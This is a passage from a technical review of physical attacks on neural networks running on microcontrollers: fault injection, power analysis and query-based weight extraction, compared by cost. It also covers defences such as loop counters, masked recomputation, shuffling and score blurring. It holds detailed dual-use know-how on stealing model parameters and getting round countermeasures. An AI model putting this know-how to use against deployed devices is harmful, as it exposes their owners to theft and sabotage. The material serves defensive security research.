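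Some of the saving may not require ranking the filters. If the filters are largely interchangeable, an attacker who ignores 15 first-layer and 24 second-layer filters chosen at random also avoids extracting 38,550 parameters and gets an equally good copy. The ranking's only benefit is the difference in fidelity between a copy built from the top-ranked filters and one built from a random selection of the same size.

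A simulation could measure that difference without a laser. The experimenter would give one copy the true weights of the top-ranked filters, give several others the true weights of randomly chosen filters, and train the rest of each copy on the same 8% of the training pictures. If the copy with the top-ranked filters agreed with the victim no more often than the others did, the attacker could skip the ranking. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

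### The fault attacks side by side

A ranking helps only an attacker who can see the network's outputs and choose which weights to recover. The attacks differ a good deal in both respects:

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker observes | Number of faults | Simulated or physical | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaine and colleagues, skipped filters | The program's source code | Labels for 100 pictures | One per picture for each exit or skipped filter | Early exits physical, single-filter skips simulated | No weights, only drops in accuracy |
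| DeepSteal, ResNet-18 | Architecture and 8% of the training pictures | Bit-flips in the attacker's own memory | 4,000 rounds of Rowhammer | Physical | 90% of the most significant bits; a copy with 91.6% fidelity |
| Hector and colleagues, convolutional network | Architecture and 8% of the training pictures | Scores from 0 to 127 | About 1.1 billion with 1,500 inputs | Simulated | 90% of the most significant bits; a copy with 85.6% fidelity |
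| Hector and colleagues, small digit network | Full access | Scores from 0 to 127 | About 74,000 | Physical | 90% of the most significant bits |
| Ren, iris and wine networks | Architecture and labelled examples | Accuracy on 75 or 89 examples | One for each of 840 or 5,880 bits, repeated over the examples | Simulated | 79% to 81% of the bits |
| SNIFF, ResNet-50 | Every layer except the last | Scores of all classes | 20,490 | Simulated | The last layer, almost exactly |
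| FaultyGarble, largest network | Architecture and the processor's layout | The decoded output | 200,832 | One kind of fault physical, the other simulated | In principle, all 100,480 weights |
| BarkBeetle, diabetes tree | Range of each feature and timing of each test | The tree's output | 29, after 732 attempts | Physical | All tests, thresholds and their order |

The safe-error attack is the best suited to using a ranking of filters, because its attacker sees the scores and can aim the laser at any bit in Flash, in any order. To recover a particular filter, the attacker must also know where its weights are in memory, which someone who knows the architecture and the software library could probably work out.

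DeepSteal's attacker sees no outputs, so has no basis for ranking parameters. SNIFF recovers only the last layer, which holds 0.4% of the parameters in the Fashion-MNIST network. An attacker using FaultyGarble could in principle leave out unimportant neurons, since each run recovers one weight, but would need a way to rank neurons inside a garbled circuit.

The numbers of faults are also hard to compare. The 1.1 billion faults in the convolutional network would take five years at 0.15 seconds each, while the 732 attempts on the diabetes tree are few for an attacker who has the device. Where faults were only simulated, the count holds only if each one does exactly what the attacker intends.

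### Power analysis

Power analysis recovers weights without disturbing the chip. The attacker records the chip's power consumption, which depends partly on the numbers it is processing. A common model assumes that consumption rises with the number of 1s in the binary form of a stored value. Suppose a neuron's running sum is 10 and the next input is 3. If the weight is 1, the new sum is 13, which is 1101 in binary and has three 1s. If the weight is 2, the new sum is 16, which is 10000 and has one. The attacker makes such predictions for every possible weight and many inputs, then chooses the weight whose predictions best fit the recordings.

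In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered the exact 32-bit value of a weight on a Cortex-M4, the type of processor core that Gaine and colleagues attacked. They succeeded 99% of the time with 171 recordings. However, they targeted only one weight, and they had first studied how power consumption varies across networks with random parameters.

The whole-network simulations by Qaiss and colleagues suggest that recovering a network's exact weights is much harder than recovering a cipher key. Without noise, fewer than ten recordings are enough to find the key of a standard cipher, but 150,000 were too few to recover every weight of their eight-layer network exactly. For an approximate copy, 5,000 had been enough.

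Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are 1/128 apart between 8 and 16. Adding a product of 0.002 or 0.003 to a sum of 8 therefore leaves exactly 8, so the attacker can't tell from that sum which weight the network used. The numbers also vary less from picture to picture in deeper layers, so the attacker has fewer distinct cases to compare.

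Their most pessimistic result may not apply to microcontrollers. With realistic noise, they exactly recovered only 33.9% of one trained network's first-layer weights from 12.24 million recordings. But they matched this noise to measurements of a graphics processor (GPU), which runs many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), who published those measurements in *BarraCUDA*, point out that microcontrollers are easier targets because they calculate in a fixed sequence.

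Qaiss and colleagues also leave open whether networks that use integers are easier to attack. Rounding should be less of a problem there, since integer sums are exact unless they overflow. The two papers are compatible because a single weight on a simple chip can be easy to recover even if a whole deep network on a GPU is not.

In *BarraCUDA*, recording the emissions for 8-bit weights on a small GPU took one day and aligning the recordings took another. Each weight then took about five minutes to calculate. At that rate, the 70,914 parameters of the Fashion-MNIST network would take 246 days on one computer. The attacker could divide this calculation among many computers and would no longer need the device, whereas a laser attack needs the device for every fault.

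Knowing which filters are important helps little in this kind of attack, because the attacker needs all the earlier filters, even the unimportant ones, before analysing a later one. The attacker can instead save work by stopping after a certain layer. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they kept, the fewer training images they needed.

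Power recordings can also directly reveal which weights are important. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke a defence that randomly skips unimportant weights by using the recordings to identify the weights it never skipped.

### Solving for weights from queries

Mathematical extraction needs neither faults nor recordings. It relies on the inputs at which a ReLU neuron switches between zero and a positive output. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2 switches where

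0.5x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 = 0

If the attacker finds that the neuron switches at (0, 0.2) and at (1, 0.7), the line through these points gives the ratio of the three parameters, 0.5 : −1 : 0.2. As with skipped neurons, the common factor doesn't matter as long as its sign is right. To determine the sign, the attacker must still find out on which side of the line the neuron is active.

An attacker can find switching points from outside the network because, along a straight path through the inputs, the scores change at a steady rate until a neuron switches, and then the rate changes. The attacker uses these points to work out the first layer's parameters, calculates that layer's outputs, and repeats the process for the next layer.

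Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) improved this approach in *Navigating the Deep*, consistently extracting at least eight layers from networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks on networks of similar width barely got past the third layer. Theirs is also the first complete method whose running time does not grow exponentially with network size.

If it worked on a microcontroller, an older attack that needed three million queries for 100,000 parameters would take about five days at 0.15 seconds per query. Full recovery of the smaller Fashion-MNIST network with laser faults takes 14.8 days. But attacks of the older kind normally need outputs with 64-bit precision. The microcontroller in the safe-error experiment reports whole numbers from 0 to 127, so rounding hides small changes in the output's rate of change.

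Attacks that use only labels look instead for bends in the boundary between two classes. Carlini and others proposed a version in 2025 that they expected to scale well with depth. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this expectation was flawed because some neurons in trained networks are active on almost every input, and the number of queries needed to find an input that switches one off can grow exponentially with depth. Leaving out such a neuron makes the calculation for the next layer wrong, so Ito and colleagues recover these neurons from their effects on later layers.

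The only unimportant neurons that mathematical extraction can skip are those that are almost never active, because the copy can replace them with zero. The attacker still has to recover a neuron that is active but has little effect on the final label, because its output enters the equations for the next layer.

Label-only attacks remain difficult in practice. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their program access to the victim network's gradients, internal values and parameters during extraction, but their copies of two CIFAR-10 networks still agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

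### Combining queries with measurements or faults

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) uses a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions to measure whether a particular neuron is active, so the attacker doesn't need to deduce this from the output. The attacker takes one input that activates the neuron and one that doesn't, and repeatedly halves the distance between them until they are very close to a point where the neuron switches. Enough of these points determine the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The method works on convolutional layers, and the only output it needs from the device is the label.

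| Network | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | About 400,000 | 88.4% |
| Five-layer fully connected network | 935,370 | About 77 million | 97.2% |
| Four-layer fully connected network | 1,721,802 | About 67 million | 93.2% |

This comes to between 39 and 82 queries per parameter, compared with 120 faulted inferences in the calculation for the safe-error attack. However, this count is only right if a single recording always shows a neuron's state correctly. In the physical test, a single recording was right 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 checks of a neuron's state, so with one recording per check, only 0.2% of the points would be correct. Repeating each check 13 times and taking the majority result raises that to 96%, but requires 13 times as many recordings.

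Most of the remaining error in the MobileNet copy came from the last layer, which Coqueret and colleagues had to train from labels. When they replaced it with the victim's last layer, fidelity rose to 99.56%. An attacker who sees scores could avoid much of this error, because the scores from ordinary runs give equations for the last layer's weights.

Coqueret and colleagues suggest that faults could replace the electromagnetic measurements. If the attacker forces a neuron's output to zero and the scores change, the neuron was active. If they don't change, it was probably inactive on that input. Skipping a single neuron would therefore help locate its switching points. The attacker can work out the neuron's weights from those points, but not from a measure of its importance.

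For one neuron in the large fully connected layer of the Fashion-MNIST network, 2,352 switching points at 40 checks each would take about 94,000 faulted inferences. The safe-error attack needs 282,000 for the same neuron with 15 inputs. But close to a switching point, an active neuron's output is almost zero, so using a skip to force it to zero hardly changes the scores. On a device with 8-bit scores, the search would probably stall well before reaching the switching point. The measurements may not have this weakness. The researchers left the idea for future work.

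### Reading the memory directly

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can't read the weights directly from the chip. Horvath and his co-authors explicitly assume that their target's software has no weakness that would expose the parameters. Many microcontrollers can block outside access to their flash memory, but a manufacturer may leave that protection off, set it up wrongly or rely on a version that attackers already know how to defeat.

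The Fashion-MNIST network's parameters take up about 71 kilobytes. An attacker who can read them from memory gets an exact copy and doesn't need to know which filters are important. Even a slow or unreliable way of reading memory would probably be better than two weeks of laser fault injection. Saving 8 of the 14.8 days therefore matters only on a chip that prevents attackers from reading its memory but still lets them inject precise faults millions of times.

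## Protecting inference against skips

Locking a chip's memory does not stop attackers from disturbing the chip while it runs. Gaine and colleagues warn that inference code is long and full of loops, so checking every step could make it far too slow. Faster defences check one property of a whole loop, or let the skip happen and make its effect harder to interpret.

### Counting the iterations

An early loop exit leaves the loop counter too low. If the loop over 32 filters ends after filter 5, a single comparison of the counter with its expected final value after the loop reveals the fault.

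Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of check on softmax, the function that turns logits into scores, in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*. Their glitch ended the loop over ten classes after the first class, so a digit-reading network labelled most pictures 0 and its accuracy fell from 95.88% to 16.09%. The protected program checks the counter after each of its two loops and checks that the scores add up to 1.

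The second check only works if the program recalculates every exponential. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and an early exit leaves only e² = 7.39 in the running total. Dividing the stored exponentials by this total gives 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so the check misses the fault. Dividing recalculated exponentials by the same total gives 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to about 1.5, so the check detects it.

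In 10,000 runs with a glitch, the protected program stopped 9,256 times. It gave the correct label in 719 runs, where the glitch had failed, and a wrong label in 25, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the network's ordinary errors. Softmax took 88.72% longer, but they consider the overall slowdown negligible because softmax is such a small part of inference.

The same check on a filter loop should also add little computation. It would miss a single-filter skip, though, because the loop still ends at 32 when a repeated addition takes the counter from 5 to 7. A second counter, which the program advances separately inside the loop, would end at 31 and reveal the skip.

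Gaine and colleagues suggest using an instruction counter to spot runs that finish too soon. For corrupted biases, they propose limiting the values a neuron can produce. In simulation, this restored the original accuracy for the four biases they tried. The limit wouldn't catch a neuron that a fault forces to zero, because zero is a normal output.

Other checks use the mathematics of the activation function. Lee and colleagues apply the inverse sigmoid to the output and compare the result with the original input. If a skipped minus sign turns 0.9 into 0.1, the inverse gives −2.2 instead of 2.2. This check caught every fault in their test. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) also uses mathematical identities to check activation functions, and detected nearly all errors in simulation.

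### Checking the program's path

Control-flow integrity means checking that a program follows a permitted path through its code. One method divides the code into basic blocks, which are stretches without branches, and updates a running signature in each block. If the program jumps to the wrong place, the signature won't match the expected value.

Gaine and colleagues call this approach promising, but one version of it, *FIPAC* (2021), slowed small embedded programs by 61% to 211%. FIPAC also relies on a security feature of newer ARM processors that the Cortex-M4 lacks.

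A scheme that checks only whether each step is permitted may also miss the early loop exit, because leaving the loop is permitted after any pass. To catch it, the scheme would also need to count the iterations or repeat the comparison. Skipping a multiplication inside a block doesn't change the path. *ARMORY* (2021) notes a related gap in one signature scheme, which can't detect branches within a basic block.

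Developers can instead write the program so that a skip has no effect. *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* gives replacements for almost all instructions in Thumb-2, the instruction set of the Cortex-M4. Each replacement still works if the processor skips any one of its instructions. A program can safely copy a value twice, but adding 1 to a counter twice would give the wrong result. The replacement for that addition therefore calculates the sum twice in a spare register and then copies it back twice. The overhead is similar to that of running the whole computation twice, and lower if the developer knows which parts are sensitive and protects only those. The guarantee covers only clean skips, but many real faults also corrupt data.

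### Computing twice with random masks

Masked recomputation covers more kinds of fault. The program computes the same result twice, each time hiding an input behind a fresh random number, and stops if the two results differ. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) introduced the idea as a defence against physical attacks. For a multiply-accumulate step with a random number r, it uses

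a × b + c = [(a + r) × b + c] − r × b

For example, 3 × 5 + 10 is 25. With r = 4 the program computes 45 − 20, and with r = 9 it computes 70 − 45. Plain repetition would also catch a single fault, but the masks help when an attacker disturbs both computations in the same way. If a fault sets the expression in square brackets to zero both times, the results differ because they are −20 and −45.

Hommes and colleagues protected a routine that copies pixels and aimed 500 electromagnetic pulses at it. The program flagged a fault in 21.4% of the attempts, and no pulse got a wrong value past the check. With only 500 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

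Two faults in the same run can defeat the check. An attacker can make both readings of a pixel return zero, so that the results agree, or corrupt one result and disable the comparison. In simulations of a protected multiply-accumulate step, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions that let a fault through when the processor skips both. They couldn't test this physically because their equipment didn't recover fast enough between pulses, but they note that other equipment does.

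A protected multiply-accumulate step takes ten instructions instead of one, and eight registers instead of four. Since inference consists mostly of such steps, Hommes and colleagues expect the network to run about ten times slower, or even slower if the processor runs out of registers.

A check that stops the program when it detects a fault can also help an attacker. In the safe-error attack, forcing a bit to 1 changes a weight only if the bit was 0. If the program reads each weight twice and stops when the readings differ, an attacker who can reliably force the bit in one reading learns that it was 0 if the program stops and 1 if it doesn't. This works even when the weight has no visible effect on the scores, which is otherwise the main obstacle to the attack. Taking the majority of three readings avoids the problem, because the program continues with the correct weight whether the bit was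 0 or 1.

### Clearing memory between runs

Clearing the memory between inferences prevents the memory effect, in which a skipped layer reuses results from an earlier picture. Gaine and colleagues consider this compulsory. They don't measure how much computation this adds, but it should be tiny. The first layer's output takes up 25,088 bytes, which a 32-bit processor can clear in 6,272 writes, while inference takes about three million multiplications per picture.

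Zeroing the memory protects a camera at a door, but it may help an attacker who wants to rank filters. A skipped filter now leaves zeros instead of old values, which gives the attacker the same clean measurement that pruning researchers use. Filling the memory with random numbers would take a little more computation and make each measurement noisier. A normal run would overwrite the random numbers, so its accuracy wouldn't change.

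### Running the filters in random order

If the program shuffles the order of its 32 filters in every run, a skip in the fifth pass is equally likely to hit any of them. Skipping any pass then lowers accuracy by the same amount on average, so the attacker can't use the timing of a skip to rank the filters by importance.

An attacker can still learn some information. Early exits now remove random groups of filters, and the attacker can average over many runs to learn how many filters the network needs. If the device reports scores and always leaves the same value in place of a skipped result, the attacker can also submit the same picture many times. Each clean skip produces one of at most 32 sets of scores, and seeing all of them takes about 130 skips on average. The attacker then knows whether a few filters stand out, but not where their weights are in memory.

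The attacker doesn't need to know which neuron in the last hidden layer was skipped. Skipping one changes the logits in proportion to its outgoing weights, and a copy of the network can arrange these neurons in any order. If the attacker sees the logits, shuffling the 24 neurons in the Fashion-MNIST network would raise the number of clean skips needed from 24 to about 91.

The device must also keep the order secret. Software usually shuffles with an algorithm that takes remainders after division, and *BlackJack* (2023) shows that a single power recording can reveal the remainders, and so the order. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, removed this leak on a Cortex-M4, and their network ran 4% to 10% slower than an unprotected one. But they shuffle only the multiplications inside each neuron. Power recordings still show where each neuron starts, and the neurons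 run in a fixed order, so an attacker could probably still choose a neuron to skip.

Hardware can shuffle the order in which filters run. BlackJack's design divides the loop over filters into 16 groups and randomly chooses which group to advance. With 32 filters, each group has two, and the first always runs before the second. A skip in the first pass can therefore hit only 16 of the filters, and a skip in the last pass only the other 16, so an attacker could compare the average importance of the two halves. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) avoids this by also choosing a random starting point, which makes every filter about equally likely to run in any pass. Narkthong and Xu describe the slowdown as negligible, compared with 13.7% to 41.8% for an earlier shuffling processor.

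The experiments with these designs use power or electromagnetic measurements. *BlackJack* lists fault injection among the attacks that shuffling can stop, but nobody appears to have measured how well a shuffled filter loop resists skips.

The closest test involves only the last step of inference, where the program picks the class with the highest score. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffled-ArgMax*, used voltage glitches to steer a microcontroller towards a wrong class of their choice. Their defence cut the attack's success rate from 56.92% to 0%, and they describe the slowdown as small. The defence combines shuffling with a loop check and a repeated decision, so the result doesn't show how much the shuffling contributed.

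### Blurring or withholding the scores

The safe-error attack requires fault-free runs on the same input to give identical scores, so a little randomness is enough to disrupt it. Hector and colleagues multiplied the channels of their network's last convolutional layer by random factors between 0.9 and 1, using eight new factors in each run. Accuracy fell from 79.40% to 79.30%. Two fault-free runs on the same input now usually give different scores, so a difference no longer proves that a fault changed a weight.

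An attacker can average the randomness away. Hector and colleagues measured how far apart two averages of the same input's scores remain, on a scale from 0 to 127:

| Runs in each average | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

They conclude that an attacker would need at least 1,000 faulted runs per input. At that rate, their three-hour laser attack would take more than four months.

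Random scaling does much less to hide which filters matter. It changes accuracy by only 0.1 points, so a filter that lowers accuracy by 20 points when skipped would be almost as easy to identify as before.

Returning only the winning label hides more and takes no computing time, though some applications need the scores. An attacker then misses every fault that leaves the label unchanged, and can't directly calculate weights from changes in the scores. The search that Hector and colleagues use to craft inputs also needs scores. But an attacker could gradually blend two pictures with different labels until the network is almost undecided, where even a small fault can change the label. The attacker could also still rank filters, but would need more pictures than with scores.

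### Protecting only the important filters

A developer who knows the importance scores can limit resource-intensive defences to the parts that matter most. Soroush and colleagues stored three copies of the most relevant 1% of weights and used the majority value. Tripling everything takes 200% more resources. In simulation, their selective version kept AlexNet's accuracy on handwritten digits within 2% of its original level, whereas accuracy fell below 30% when the largest 1% of weights were protected instead. However, their published algorithm injects faults only into the critical weights, so the test may be weak evidence about faults in the other 99%.

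Extra copies of a weight don't help if the processor skips the computation that uses it. Against skips, the developer would have to repeat the computation for the chosen filters. If masked recomputation makes each multiplication ten times slower, the rough cost for the Fashion-MNIST network would be:

| Protected part | Share of multiplications | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Four first-layer filters | 0.9% | 8.5% |
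| All 32 first-layer filters | 7.5% | 68% |
| Whole network | 100% | 900% |

The published work on selective protection doesn't seem to consider whether an attacker could use the protection to identify the important filters. A filter that takes ten times as long as its neighbours should be easy to spot in a power recording, without injecting any faults. The attacker could also skip each filter in turn and note which skips trigger an alarm. Either method would reveal which filters the developer chose to protect, and that selection is probably more accurate than a ranking from faulted outputs.

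Defences against power analysis have already faced a similar attack. *MACPruning* (2025) randomly drops input pixels to confuse an attacker's measurements, but spares the important ones to preserve accuracy. Casalino and colleagues' attack exploited this kind of exception.

Protecting a whole layer would avoid singling out any filter. Protecting only the important filters and some unimportant ones as decoys would add less running time. With four important filters and four decoys, the extra running time in the example doubles to 17%, and the attacker has eight candidates instead of four. The decoys would have to stay the same in every run, because otherwise the attacker could identify the important filters as the ones the program always protects.
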